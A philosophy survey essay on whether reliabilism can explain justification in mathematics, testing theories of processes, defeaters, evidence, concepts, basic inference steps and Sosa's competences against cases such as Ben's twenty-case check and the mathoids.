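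Goldman later distinguished between strong justification, which requires a reliable process, and weak justification, which a person has if she is blameless but her process is unreliable. On this view, Renée's beliefs are weakly justified. BonJour objected that people judge her to be no less justified than anyone else, not merely justified in some other sense. Robert Audi pointed out that a victim of brainwashing may be blameless too, though Renée's beliefs seem to have more in their favour. Ben may also be blameless if nobody has taught him what a proof is, in which case weak justification would not distinguish him from Renée either.

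Whether perception leads to truth depends on what the world is like, but 40² + 40 + 41 is divisible by 41 in every possible world. Moving to normal worlds can therefore change only which claims Ben meets. People generally believe that whole numbers raise many kinds of question and that a few examples do not prove a rule, so his check will often mislead him in worlds that fit these beliefs. But if the relevant general beliefs are those of people who have only ever had Ben's curriculum, the normal worlds will resemble his school.

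The demon case also gives reliabilists a reason to ignore Ben's curriculum. Suppose Ben has a twin at another school who has done the same exercises and had the same thoughts, but whose teachers will soon go on to primes. If each boy's reliability depends on what his own school will teach, Ben is justified in believing the formula for cubes and his twin is not. Anyone who thinks that Renée is as justified as her undeceived counterpart should find this hard to accept, because the twins are alike in everything that has happened in their minds. A reliabilist who changes her theory to accommodate Renée therefore has a reason to measure both boys' reliability over the same range. That range could still be the one Ben's school covers, but it would be odd to judge the twin by a curriculum he doesn't have.

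Transglobal reliability, the wider requirement that Henderson and Horgan proposed in connection with Fortuna's yellow barns, treats the twins alike. Renée's way of forming beliefs would work in most possible surroundings, though not in hers, and Ada's rules work in all of them. Ben's check fails wherever people ask about primes or inequalities, so his belief is unjustified even at school. The drawback, as Graham's birds illustrate, is that a method can serve its users well where they live and still fail this test.

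The mathoids pass, because Fermat's last theorem is true whatever their surroundings. A critic might reply that, in other surroundings, the person who alters the children's minds could have implanted false theorems instead. But evolution or upbringing could also have left people with false convictions about simple sums, and if the critic's possibility counts against the mathoids, this one should count against everyone else's belief that 0 + 1 = 1.

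In *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, Baysan (2017) argues that reliabilists do not need to appeal to other worlds to deal with Renée's case. Like Alston, he treats reliability as a disposition, and he stresses that a thing can have a disposition it never manifests. A vase may be fragile even though a sorcerer casts a protective spell whenever something strikes it. Similarly, Renée's perception may be disposed to produce true beliefs although the demon always prevents it from doing so. Madison replies that it must at least be possible for the disposition to manifest. If the demon deceives Renée's counterparts in every world where they exist, there are no circumstances in which her perception would lead to truth. Madison also points out that a vase's fragility presumably depends on its own structure, whereas a process's reliability depends partly on its surroundings.

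Ben's case is the reverse of the vase's. His check is disposed to produce false beliefs about claims outside a certain class, and his school happens to keep those claims away from him. Madison's point about surroundings has less force here, because a false claim that passes the check is false everywhere. On Baysan's approach, a reliabilist can therefore say that the check was unreliable all along and that the school hid this. She still needs to say which circumstances are the right ones for showing reliability. Baysan doesn't define them, and a defender of Ben could insist that the right ones are those at his school.

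### Clairvoyants, implanted thermometers and defeaters

Reliability may also be insufficient for justification, as BonJour argued using Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no evidence about his power. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to believe it. If he does not, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should treat his belief about it as a stray hunch. Lehrer gives a similar case, in which a surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the result. Truetemp is only slightly puzzled by these thoughts, and he accepts them without ever checking a thermometer. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer denies that he knows it.

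Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, argues that on the most natural reading of the story, Truetemp's belief is not reliably formed. The device makes him think of a temperature, but he believes it only when he accepts the thought, and accepting puzzling thoughts without reflection is an unreliable habit, even if it happens to do him no harm. Ben's habit of accepting whatever passes his check looks similar. The mathoids' case is different, because Fermat's last theorem seems as plain to them as simple sums do to other people, so they are not accepting a puzzling thought.

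Lyons thinks that Norman's belief is unjustified because of where his power came from. On his theory, a belief that does not depend on inference is justified only if it comes from what he calls a primal system, whose workings are hidden from introspection and which develops through both learning and innate constraints. Sight is a primal system, but a device implanted by a surgeon is not. Lyons contrasts Norman with an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance, and he says the alien's clairvoyant beliefs are justified.

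This is one of the few reliabilist proposals that count against the mathoids, since someone implanted their convictions when they were in first grade. But it would allow the same convictions to be justified in creatures whose species had evolved to find Fermat's last theorem obvious, even if those creatures couldn't defend it any better. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines one of the clairvoyant aliens being born without the power and gaining an even better one from radioactive waste an hour later. He is inclined to think her beliefs are just as justified as her relatives'.

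Goldman replied that Norman's belief is defeated, meaning that something else he has reason to believe takes away its justification. If he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now that his hunches kept turning out to be true. He hasn't, so he has reason to think that he has no such power. Beddor supports this with the case of a clairvoyant baby who believes that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has not yet had time to notice whether his hunches turn out to be true, and his belief seems justified to Beddor.

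The mathoids have no defeater of this sort, because Berry's story gives them no reason to doubt. An adult in an ordinary town who woke up one day and found the theorem obvious would have one, since he would know that other people had needed a long proof.

Ben does have a defeater, and he can find it using what he already knows. The claim that every whole number is below 20 passes his check but is false. A single failure is enough to show that a step is not a proof, although it would not stop anyone from trusting their eyes. The objection to Ben therefore does not depend on what his school will teach him next. Cleo has no similar problem, because the claim about whole numbers is not a polynomial identity.

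Whether reliabilists can use this depends on how they explain defeat. Goldman's early proposal, which he illustrated with Jones's memories of being seven, was that a belief is defeated if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. Ben has such a process only if reflecting on the number 20 would change his mind. If he were too stubborn to change it, his belief would be undefeated, so he would benefit from being stubborn.

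Beddor gives two further objections. In the first, Dina sees a red sculpture, and a member of staff called Steph tells her that it is white but lit by red lights. The curator then explains that Steph is thinking of another exhibit. Dina is now justified again in believing that the sculpture is red, but believing Steph is still a generally reliable process, and it would lead her to give up that belief. In the second, Harry is looking at a tree. He can predict very accurately what a certain sceptical philosopher would advise, and if he made the prediction he would suspend judgement about whether there is a tree. He is still justified in believing that there is one, because he has no good reason to consult the sceptic.

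On Beddor's own account, a person has a reason to believe something if a reliable process available to her would lead from a state she is in, such as an experience, to that belief. Conditionally reliable processes then lead from these reasons to further ones. A defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false or that its grounds do not indicate the truth, and it stops counting if something else defeats it. This account gives the right results for Dina and Harry. Ben has a defeater even if he is stubborn, provided he can draw the conclusion about the number 20. A child who could follow Ben's check but could not reflect on it in this way would have no defeater, and would be more like the clairvoyant baby.

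### Safety and sensitivity

Robert Nozick held that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that if the claim had been false and the person had used the same method, she would not have believed it. Other philosophers require safety, meaning that the claim is true in the closest possible situations where she believes it by that method. Suppose someone looks out of her window and sees a dog. Her belief that there is a dog is sensitive if she would not have held it had there been no dog, and safe if she wouldn't easily have held it falsely.

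These are conditions on knowledge, and both imply that the belief is true, so a reliabilist about justification would need weaker versions. A more serious problem is that any belief in a necessary truth meets them. The formula for cubes could not be false, so Ben's belief in it cannot fail the sensitivity condition, and he is right whenever he believes it. The same is true of Ada, the mathoids and someone who guesses.

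The usual repair is to consider what else the method would lead the person to believe in similar situations. A guesser then fails, because she could easily have guessed a different formula. Ben passes at school, because his check works on every exercise he could easily have had. For example, if a textbook misprinted the 2 in the formula for cubes as a 3, the two sides would differ at n = 1 and he would reject it.

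But there are false formulas for the same sum that he would accept:

0³ + 1³ + … + n³ = (n(n + 1)/2)² + n(n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − 19)

The added product is the one from the identity of degree 20, so this formula passes Ben's check just as the true one does and first fails at n = 20. Cleo could tell which of the two formulas was correct, because the false one has degree 20, but Ben could not.

This makes Ben's belief unsafe only if the false formula counts as a similar case. The formula concerns the same sum, but no teacher would ever set it. His belief is safe if similar cases are those that could easily have happened to him, but it may be unsafe if they are those mathematically close to the claim he believes. Appealing to safety therefore brings back the problem of choosing a range. The mathoids' beliefs are safe unless the person who altered them could easily have chosen a false theorem, and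 in Berry's story that person chose from theorems that mathematicians had already proved.

### Adding evidence to reliability

The natural complaint about Ben is that his evidence is not good enough, and several philosophers have tried to add evidence to reliabilism. Evidentialism is the view that a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it. Comesaña combined evidentialism with reliabilism by requiring that a reliable process take some of the person's evidence as its input. He argued that Norman has no evidence about where the President is, because the belief just pops into his head.

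Ben's evidence is twenty pairs of matching numbers. They fit the true formula for cubes, but also infinitely many false ones, such as the formula above. The true formula is far simpler, which is some reason to prefer it, but only Cleo's knowledge about degrees rules out all the rivals. If justification depends on evidence, Ben may have some justification for believing the formula, but less than Cleo, and he has none for thinking the matter is settled.

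A hybrid theory needs the right account of when evidence supports a belief to reach this verdict. Suppose evidence supports a belief when the belief is objectively very likely to be true given the evidence. Any claimed identity of low degree that passes Ben's check is certain to be true, so his evidence would support his belief perfectly.

Beddor describes an example that led Comesaña to give up this account. A trainee doctor sees symptoms that only one disease can cause, but he hasn't studied the subject and doesn't know of the connection. The symptoms make it objectively certain that the patient has the disease, yet they don't seem to support his believing it. Ben is in the same position, since he doesn't know what connects twenty matches to the truth of an identity. The comparison helps explain why his belief seems worse than Cleo's even where neither can go wrong.

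Comesaña now explains support by a kind of probability that he does not reduce to objective chances or to proportions of true beliefs. Beddor points out that this abandons one of reliabilism's main attractions, explaining justification without terms like "evidence". This approach also doesn't obviously help with mathematics, because if the probabilities obey the standard rules, everybody's evidence still supports the formula for cubes completely. The theory would then have to explain Ben's fault by how he uses his evidence.

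Beddor would rather explain evidence by reliability. His account of reasons does this, and he also considers a version for degrees of confidence, which replaces truth with accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose Ben is always completely confident of what passes his check, while a more careful pupil stops at 0.9:

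| Claims that pass the check | Ben's average error | Careful pupil's average error |
|---|---|---|
| All true, as at Ben's school | 0 | 0.01 |
| One in ten false | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Changing from beliefs to degrees of confidence does not distinguish Ben from a more careful pupil unless something else determines the range. At school, Ben's overconfidence makes him more accurate, and the careful pupil does better only when the range includes some false claims that pass.

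Requiring evidence also seems to exclude the mathoids, who believe Fermat's last theorem without any argument or observation. But most people believe that 0 + 1 = 1 in the same way. A defender of the requirement could say that finding a sum obvious is evidence for it, but then the mathoids would have the same kind of evidence for the theorem. Beddor raises a similar difficulty about Norman, whose clairvoyance might produce a distinctive feeling that reliably indicates where the President is.

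### Accepting that the mathoids or Ben are justified

Ada is justified on all of these proposals if we ignore her slips, and so is Cleo, except perhaps when ordinary descriptions decide what her method is. The verdicts on the other agents vary:

| Reply | Ben at school | Mathoids | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe methods as people ordinarily do | Probably unjustified | Unclear | The verdict depends on how observers talk |
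| Divide methods by statistical relevance | Justified | Justified | Lucky circumstances can make a bad method count as good |
| Describe methods by mental procedure | Depends on the range | Justified | The range is still open |
| Require a primal system | Depends on the range | Unjustified | Identical convictions differ in status because of their origins |
| Measure reliability in normal worlds | Unjustified if normal mathematics is varied | Justified | Normality depends on what people believe |
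| Require success in very varied surroundings | Unjustified | Justified | Some useful local methods fail |
| Require that there be no defeater | Not justified in treating the formula as proved, if he can reflect on the number 20 | Justified | Explaining defeat by reliability is difficult |
| Require safety across similar claims | Depends on which claims are similar | Justified | The range problem returns |
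| Require evidence | Less justified than Cleo | Unjustified if obviousness is not evidence | Simple arithmetic may be unjustified too |

On most of the replies, the mathoids still count as justified. A reliabilist who accepts this has to explain why so many people disagree. Goldman suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of good and bad processes, built up from experience of what is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this approved-list reliabilism. Nobody has met a mathoid, so finding a hard theorem obvious is not on anyone's list of good processes, and it resembles guesswork, which is on the list of bad ones. People could therefore judge the mathoids unjustified even if reliability is what makes beliefs justified.

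Nagel argues that this kind of explanation is incomplete, because we would expect people to have no clear reaction, rather than a negative one, to a process that matches nothing on either list. The resemblance to guesswork may explain the negative reaction in the mathoids' case. But if a reliabilist may dismiss any unwelcome intuition as a mistaken comparison, she can no longer use welcome ones as evidence for her theory, and Goldman's original case for reliabilism rested largely on such intuitions.

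Accepting that Ben is justified at school is harder to defend. His method matches hasty generalisation, which Goldman himself listed as a bad source of belief, and the twin whose teachers will go on to primes would have to be either unjustified, despite having the same thoughts, or justified by a method that is about to mislead him. A reliabilist could reduce the difficulty by distinguishing Ben's belief that the formula for cubes is true from his belief that he has proved it. At his school, the formulas he comes to believe are always true, but his beliefs that he has proved them are always false, because twenty calculations without the fact about roots do not prove anything about every n. His way of deciding that he has a proof is therefore completely unreliable even there, while Ada's works well.

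This separates Ada from Ben without widening the range, and it explains part of the feeling that something is wrong with him. It would also make his belief in the formula unjustified if he inferred it from the belief that he had proved it, since Goldman's principle for inference requires justified premises. But Ben, as described, goes straight from the twenty cases to the formula. The distinction doesn't help with the mathoids, because they don't think they have a proof of Fermat's last theorem and see no need for one.

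## Which steps a reasoner may take without further argument

Ada also relies on things she hasn't proved. Her argument for the formula for cubes assumes the principle of induction, and she uses modus ponens without argument. The mathoids accept Fermat's last theorem without argument, and Ben does the same with the step from twenty cases to every case. If reliability does not explain why only Ada's basic steps are acceptable, perhaps some other feature of them does.

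A reliabilist can already exclude Ben by requiring that steps in a proof never lead from truth to falsehood, so excluding him would not show that such a feature is needed. The mathoids are the harder test because their steps meet this requirement.

### Steps that seem right

Huemer's view, phenomenal conservatism, is that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it unless she has reason to doubt it. The survey article *Apriority* points out that views of this kind could explain perception and reasoning in the same way. Blood looks red, which justifies people in believing that it is red. It also seems true, though not to the senses, that aliens either exist or don't, which justifies people in believing that too.

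Ben's step seems right to him, so he has some justification for taking it, at least until he reflects on the number 20. The mathoids have some justification for believing Fermat's last theorem, and nothing in their lives undermines it. A phenomenal conservative may accept these results, but she can't use the way a step seems to explain why Ada's step is better than Ben's. Schechter also doubts that the feeling is common enough to explain why ordinary reasoning is justified. People usually reason without any sense of obviousness, and tend to notice one only when they reflect on a simple inference.

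Gilbert Harman requires even less. He holds that people may continue with whatever beliefs and methods they start with until these conflict. Ben's check conflicts with his other beliefs as soon as he considers the number 20, while the mathoids' convictions never do. Boghossian objects that people need rules of logic to determine whether their beliefs conflict, so Harman's view already assumes an answer about which rules are acceptable.

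BonJour appeals to something stronger than a seeming. He thinks that a person who considers a valid inference carefully can directly see that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Nobody can see that an invalid inference is valid, so Ben only has the impression of such an insight. It is harder to deny that the mathoids, Schechter's aliens, have it. Schechter asks why they can't see that the Fermat rule is valid if people can see that modus ponens is.

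To answer, BonJour would have to explain what this insight consists in. He suggests that when someone thinks about triangles, her thought itself contains the property of triangularity. Boghossian replies that this would be equally true of the thought that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees and the thought that they add up to 320, so it can't explain why only the first is justified.

Elijah Chudnoff's more definite proposal involves mental pictures whose structure resembles that of the mathematical objects they represent. But Berry points out that whether a picture resembles the numbers can depend on difficult mathematics. For example, a certain picture might represent them correctly only if Fermat's last theorem is true. Creatures who naturally used that picture could "see" the theorem, but they would still have no argument for it that other people found adequate.

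### Simple steps and the demand to see that they are valid

A reliabilist might restrict her theory to simple inferences, which would allow modus ponens and exclude the leap to Fermat's last theorem. Boghossian, who had often heard this suggestion in conversation but couldn't find it in print, asks what "simple" means. If a simple inference is one whose validity is easy to grasp, then the thinker's grasp of its validity justifies the conclusion, and reliability plays no part in the explanation. If "simple" means something else, it is unclear why simplicity should matter to justification.

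Schechter considers another meaning, on which some conclusions follow from their premises directly and others only through intermediate steps, regardless of what anyone finds easy. He compares this with physics, where some laws are more fundamental than others, but nobody is justified in believing a law merely because it is fundamental. The length of the shortest proof is no better a measure, because it depends on which rules the proof may use. If the Fermat rule is allowed, the theorem takes four lines to prove. Simplicity alone does not exclude Ben's step either, since it is as easy to state and follow as any of Ada's.

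The idea that a thinker must recognize that her inference is valid has some appeal of its own. To infer something, a person must take her premises to support her conclusion; it isn't enough for one belief to cause another. Boghossian accepts this, and thinks that in a deduction she takes the premises to support the conclusion partly because she takes them to guarantee it. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, argues that reasoning must reflect the reasoner's own view of her evidence, and that theories that treat reasoning as essentially rule-following do not capture this well.

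Ben meets the demand, since he takes his twenty cases to guarantee the formula. The mathoids also take Fermat's last theorem to support the results they derive from it. To exclude anyone, the demand would have to be that the person is justified in taking her premises to support her conclusion. But this leads to a problem that Lewis Carroll raised in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Consider a step from Ada's proof:

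- If the formula for cubes holds for 0, it holds for 1.
- It holds for 0.
- Therefore, it holds for 1.

Suppose a reasoner who draws a conclusion by modus ponens is justified in it only if she can justifiably believe that the step is valid. Even if she knows by insight that modus ponens is always valid, she still has to apply this knowledge to the step. She would have to reason that if the step is an instance of modus ponens, then it is valid; that it is an instance; and that it is therefore valid. This reasoning itself uses modus ponens so, as Boghossian argues, she would have to be able to use the rule justifiably before she could be justified in using it.

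Boghossian thinks it would not help if the reasoner had insight into the particular step instead, because she would then have to infer from the step's validity that she is justified in drawing the conclusion. Crispin Wright suggested that a defender of insight could deny that she needs this inference. Seeing that the step is valid might justify the conclusion directly, much as seeing a blue sky justifies the belief that it is blue. Boghossian thinks the case is more like seeing dark clouds and believing that it will rain. That belief depends on an inference, even if nobody mentions it.

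He concludes that some inferences must be "blind", meaning they justify their conclusions even though the thinker can offer no reason for them. One could still demand reasons for every step that isn't basic. Cleo would meet this demand, because she can explain why twenty cases are enough. But Ben treats the step from twenty cases as basic, so the demand doesn't apply to him unless there is an independent reason not to allow that step as basic.

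### Steps that come with a concept

Christopher Peacocke and Boghossian both try to answer this by considering what it takes to have a concept. Someone who always refused to use modus ponens would not seem to understand "if". Boghossian argues that a person can't be blamed for making this inference without a reason, because she couldn't have thoughts involving "if" at all unless she were willing to make it.

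Peacocke also offers an explanation of why such inferences are reliable. On his view, a concept refers to whatever makes the inferences that define it preserve truth. If nothing could make them preserve truth, there is no concept. For example, Arthur Prior's invented word "tonk" has one rule that leads from "p" to "p tonk q" and another that leads from "p tonk q" to "q". Together they would allow any claim to be inferred from any other. No meaning for "tonk" could make both rules preserve truth, so on Peacocke's view it expresses no concept.

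This gives a good reason to exclude Ben. His step is not part of the ordinary concept of a whole number, since Ada has that concept and rejects the step. He also cannot have a special concept that includes it, because his check would lead him to believe that every whole number is below 20, and he also believes that 20 is a whole number. Since nothing could make both beliefs true, his rules, like those for "tonk", fail to define a concept, whichever school he attends.

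The mathoids are more difficult. Berry points out that one person may base her arithmetic on induction and another on the equivalent least number principle. Both are thinking about the same numbers, so neither principle seems necessary for having the concept of number. Peacocke could count a principle as part of the concept if it follows from whatever each person with the concept accepts. But then Fermat's last theorem would be part of it too, since Wiles proved it. Requiring a short derivation would exclude the theorem, but what counts as short seems to depend on how quickly humans reason.

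Berry also invents a concept, "schnumber", that includes the theorem from the start. It has three rules:

1. The schnumbers satisfy the Peano axioms, which are the standard axioms for the whole numbers and include induction.
2. No shorter initial part of the schnumbers satisfies those axioms.
3. Fermat's last theorem holds for the schnumbers.

Because Fermat's last theorem is true, the ordinary whole numbers satisfy all three rules. The concept therefore has something to refer to and passes Peacocke's test. Anyone who has the concept can then prove the theorem for whole numbers in a few lines. By a standard result in logic, anything satisfying the Peano axioms begins with an exact copy of the whole numbers. Rule 2 excludes any shorter initial part that satisfies the axioms, so this copy must include all the schnumbers. If the theorem failed for some whole numbers, it would also fail for their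 counterparts among the schnumbers, which would contradict rule 3. The theorem therefore holds for the whole numbers.

Every step of this is valid, but it seems no better than the mathoids' practice of starting from the theorem. One could object that rule 3 is redundant because it follows from the other two, but people's ordinary rules for whole numbers are also redundant, since people find both induction and the least number principle obvious. Berry can also change rule 1 to "if Fermat's last theorem holds for the schnumbers, they satisfy the Peano axioms", which removes the redundancy.

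Boghossian had already faced a similar difficulty with "flurg", a concept he invented. Its two rules lead from "x is an elliptic equation" to "x is flurg", and from "x is flurg" to "x can be correlated with a modular form". Anyone who follows both reaches, in two steps, a deep result that was central to Wiles's proof. Boghossian accepts that flurg is a concept but calls it defective, because nobody can have it without believing the theory that comes with it. People can have a good scientific concept and still doubt its theory. To have the concept of a neutrino, for example, a physicist only needs to accept that if anything fits neutrino theory, neutrinos do.

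The same treatment works for schnumbers. Having the concept would entitle someone to believe only that if anything satisfies the three rules, the schnumbers do. This belief does not imply Fermat's last theorem, because it does not imply that anything satisfies the rules. Boghossian makes an exception for the most basic logical concepts, such as "if". Nobody could adopt a conditional version of "if" without already using "if" to state the condition, so having the concept entitles someone to use modus ponens without further argument.

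Berry replies that this justifies too little of what ordinary mathematicians believe. Ada's concept of a whole number would entitle her to believe only that if there are whole numbers, induction holds for them. But mathematicians who use facts about the real numbers to prove a claim about the whole numbers conclude that the claim is true, not that it is true if there are real numbers. Following Michael Potter, Berry adds that knowing arithmetic includes at least knowing that its axioms are consistent, which does not follow from claims about what numbers would be like if there were any. Boghossian's reply excludes the mathoids, but Ada would therefore need some other justification for induction.

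Schechter doubts that concepts explain even the status of modus ponens. He cites Williamson's example of the logician Vann McGee, who has surely mastered the concept "if" but does not accept modus ponens in full generality. Some concepts also come with bad inferences. People who had the concept "Boche", a French slur for Germans used in the First World War, would infer that someone was brutish from the belief that he was German. Having the concept did not by itself justify that inference.

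Allowing only harmless concepts, meaning roughly those that add no new conclusions about the things people could already think about, wouldn't exclude the Fermat rule, since Wiles's proof reaches the same conclusions without it. If none of the steps in a long proof can lead a person astray, a rule that goes directly from the beginning to the end can't either. Schechter therefore suggests asking whether a rule is important instead of whether it is harmless. A rule that skips many important steps may be quite unimportant itself, because people can always take those steps instead.

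### Steps that people cannot do without

Enoch and Schechter had already developed a theory of this kind, starting from a story by Hans Reichenbach. A blind man lost in the mountains feels his way along a path with a stick. He does not know whether the path leads to safety or over a cliff, but following it is reasonable, because it is his only chance of getting out. Enoch and Schechter think that people are in a similar position with their basic methods of reasoning. They hold that a thinker is justified in using a method as basic, at least until something counts against it, if reason requires her to engage in some project and two conditions hold:

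1. She can succeed in the project by using the method.
2. She cannot succeed in it if the method is ineffective, meaning that she could not succeed by using it.

Their examples of required projects are explaining the world, deciding what to do, planning for the future and evaluating one's own thinking. Modus ponens qualifies because planning depends on it. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains can't carry out her plan unless she draws the right conclusion when it rains.

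Ben's check fails the second condition even if mathematics is a required project. Enoch and Schechter ask what a person with the same abilities could do in different circumstances, so we have to consider other schools as well as Ben's. In a school where his check was ineffective, he could still succeed by learning to prove things as Ada does.

Berry points out that the mathoids can prove exactly the same theorems as other people, so their methods succeed in exactly the same situations. If mathematics is a required project and other people's methods meet the two conditions, the mathoids' methods do too.

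Berry's pea-soup case targets inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whatever would best explain one's evidence, which is the example Enoch and Schechter discuss most. In the pea-soup world, this method would lead a person to false beliefs about almost everything. But someone who started out nearly certain that the ordinary laws of nature hold only within five feet, with soup beyond, would understand her world well. So a person can succeed at explaining the world where inference to the best explanation is ineffective, and the second condition fails for a method that nearly everyone considers justified.

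The objection fails as it stands, because Enoch and Schechter count only sufficiently close possibilities, and the pea-soup world is surely not one of them. Berry finds two problems with this restriction. First, the laws of chemistry also hold in all the close possibilities, so the doctoroids would be justified in starting from those laws. Second, brains in vats may not be so remote, since actual physics seems to allow them. A brain that assumed it was in a vat might do better than one that reasoned normally, for example by asking its keepers to let it out. The first problem is more serious, because it arises even if everyone agrees about which possibilities are close.

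Schechter later revised the theory on his own, which helps with both the mathoids and the doctoroids. He assesses whole packages of rules instead of single rules. A package is acceptable if a thinker can succeed in a required project by using it, and if it is sufficiently minimal and not ad hoc. The thinker must succeed by using the rules, not merely as a side effect of using them. Suppose a tobacco company gives a large research grant to anyone who infers, of each tobacco product, that it is harmless. Explanations produced with the grant would be only a side effect of the inference, since the inference itself doesn't explain anything.

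A package is more minimal the less it commits its user to. Suppose a rule leads from "p" and "if p then q" both to "q" and to the further claim that the Fermat rule preserves truth. This rule is at least as useful as modus ponens, but it commits its user to something nobody needs for planning or explaining. The aliens' reasoning has the same fault, and presumably the mathoids' does too. They could carry out all the required projects without treating Fermat's last theorem as basic, so the step is too large. Ben's step also adds a commitment that is unnecessary, and in his case the commitment is false.

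If minimality were all that mattered, however, people should prefer a version of modus ponens that doesn't apply to conclusions about narwhals, since it commits them to less. Schechter excludes this version as ad hoc, but admits that he still needs to explain what makes a rule ad hoc and why that matters to responsible thinking. He also allows several packages, since a logic can start with "not" and "and" or with "not" and "if".

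It is less clear whether Schechter's theory supports Ada. Planning for rain requires modus ponens but not a principle about every whole number. Scientific explanation uses a lot of mathematics and may require induction, but Schechter argues only about the simplest rules of logic. The theory also makes the size of a step depend on who takes it. The Fermat rule would be a small step for creatures that could not plan or explain anything without it. Schechter claims that the problems with this approach look more manageable than those of its rivals, but does not claim to have solved them all.

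### Human psychology and useful conventions

If the size of a step depends on the thinker, the line between good and bad starting points may reflect what human beings are like, which was one of the options Berry compared with being edible. The acceptable starting points would then be the truths that people tend to find obvious. They must be true because people also find some invalid inferences obvious, as Johnson-Laird and Savary's card problems illustrate. Ben's step is unacceptable because it is invalid, however many people find it compelling. The mathoids' starting points are true, and are unacceptable only because human beings don't find them obvious.

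Dogramaci reaches a more radical conclusion from the idea that people call rules rational to get everyone to use the same ones. A theory of rational deduction would have to specify a property that all and only rational rules have, and that explains why they are rational. Dogramaci argues that if the choice of rules is conventional, there is no such property, so nothing explains why modus ponens is rational and Peirce's rule is not.

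Still, a rule does not become rational among a group of people just because they adopt it. Dogramaci imagines aliens who all use Peirce's rule and never modus ponens. They might apply a word that sounds like "rational" to their own rules, but it would mean something different. In the ordinary English sense, modus ponens would still be rational among them and Peirce's rule would not. By the same reasoning, the mathoids' reliance on Fermat's last theorem is not rational even in their own colony.

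Dogramaci also distinguishes between accepting a rule that others reject and misapplying one that everyone shares. Someone might misapply a shared rule by believing an instance of Peirce's law because he mistakes it for a statement of the form "if A then A", which he would be right to accept. Ben's mistake is to accept a rule that others reject, since he applies it exactly as he means to.

Schechter finds it hard to believe that so many good rules share no feature that the bad ones lack. He adds that philosophers who hold this view would have nothing reassuring to say if someone asked why they rely on modus ponens. The good rules do seem to share a feature, which is that their steps are small. Dogramaci could reply that a step seems small to people because they all take it, but this would not give anyone a reason to trust the step.

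Both proposals give a reliabilist some help. If the mathoids' only fault is that their starting points differ from other people's, they may be just as able to reach the truth. But she would still be wrong about the ordinary meaning of "justified" if people use the word partly to mark that difference. Neither proposal gives her a new objection to Ben, and a group that never left his school would benefit greatly from agreeing on his rule.

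## Competences understood as reliable dispositions

The theories discussed so far assess methods, evidence or single steps of reasoning. Virtue epistemologists instead treat the qualities of thinkers as fundamental and explain knowledge and justification in terms of them, according to a definition by Heather Battaly that Ichikawa and Jarvis use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* divides virtue epistemologists into responsibilists, who emphasise traits such as conscientiousness, and reliabilists. According to *Reliabilist Virtue Epistemology* (2018), virtue reliabilists hold that knowledge is true belief produced by intellectual excellence, which they understand as a reliable disposition to reach the truth. Good eyesight, a good memory and skill at deduction are typical examples.

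Ada is a better mathematician than Ben, so it seems that her belief in the formula for cubes comes from mathematical ability and his does not. Whether a virtue reliabilist can say this depends on what she thinks an ability is.

### Sosa's archer

Sosa compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it is skilful, but it can be both and still hit by luck. One gust of wind might blow a well-aimed arrow off course and a second might blow it back. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it hits because of the archer's skill. Kallestrup (2020) summarises Sosa's view that knowledge is apt belief, or belief that is accurate because it is adroit. Smith's belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona is like the arrow that the second gust blew back. He reasoned well, but his belief was true only because Brown happened to be in Barcelona.

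An archer who is asleep or in the dark would miss, but she still has her skill. Sosa therefore divides a complete competence into three parts. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) describes them. The seat is the innermost skill, the shape is the person's overall inner state at the time, and the situation is the external circumstances that success requires. In Sosa's usual example, a good driver who is drunk still has the seat but is in bad shape, and a sober one on an icy road is in a bad situation. People judge whether someone can drive by how well she would drive when sober on an ordinary road.

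Sosa (1991), in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, had already defined a virtue by a field of claims and a set of conditions. Someone has the virtue if she would most likely be right about any claim in the field whenever she met the conditions. The field of human sight might include the colours and shapes of things at arm's length in good light. It would include squares but not thousand-sided figures, which people cannot recognise by looking. A virtue is also relative to an environment, such as the surface of the earth, though Sosa suggests that armchair reflection may not need a particular one.

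Sosa distinguishes a virtue from its ground, the inner nature that gives a person the disposition. Two people can share a virtue even if very different things go on inside them, just as a ball and a cylinder will both roll down a slope despite their different shapes. Martians, for example, might recognise colours and shapes with organs very unlike human eyes.

### Intuition and the decision to try

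For Sosa, an intuition is an attraction to accept a claim that someone feels just from understanding and considering it. He objects to treating intuitions as the foundation of a priori justification because such an attraction can come from bias or superstition (quoted in Ichikawa and Jarvis). On his view, an intuition supports a belief only if it comes from a competence to tell true claims from false ones in some field. This is stricter than phenomenal conservatism, since Ben's step is no longer acceptable just because it seems right to him. But his attraction to claims that pass his check is an excellent guide to polynomial identities of low degree, so whether it comes from a competence depends on which field is relevant.

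In 2011 Sosa added a second-order competence, the ability to judge when to try. Unlike an archer in a contest, who has to shoot when her turn comes, a hunter picks her shots, so one can assess both how well she shoots and how well she chooses. Thinkers also have to judge which questions they can settle. Most people rightly form no belief about whether the number of stars is odd or even. But a thinker can also be too cautious. Amir, for example, has normal eyesight but looks at a blue hydrangea and remains undecided about its colour.

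Cleo is better than Ben at judging when to rely on twenty cases, because she does so only where they are enough, whereas he does so for every claim. But a reliabilist presumably has to explain this second-order competence as a reliable disposition too, namely a disposition to try when one would succeed. At school Ben always tries and always succeeds, so by this measure his judgement is perfect. He is like a hunter who fires at everything she sees, but lives in a wood so dense that she never sees anything out of range.

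### How the range problem returns

The argument from range that the critic used against process reliabilism applies to Sosa's definitions as well:

1. A competence is a disposition to succeed when one is in the right shape and the right situation.
2. Failures in the wrong situation do not count against it, just as missing in the dark does not make someone a bad archer.
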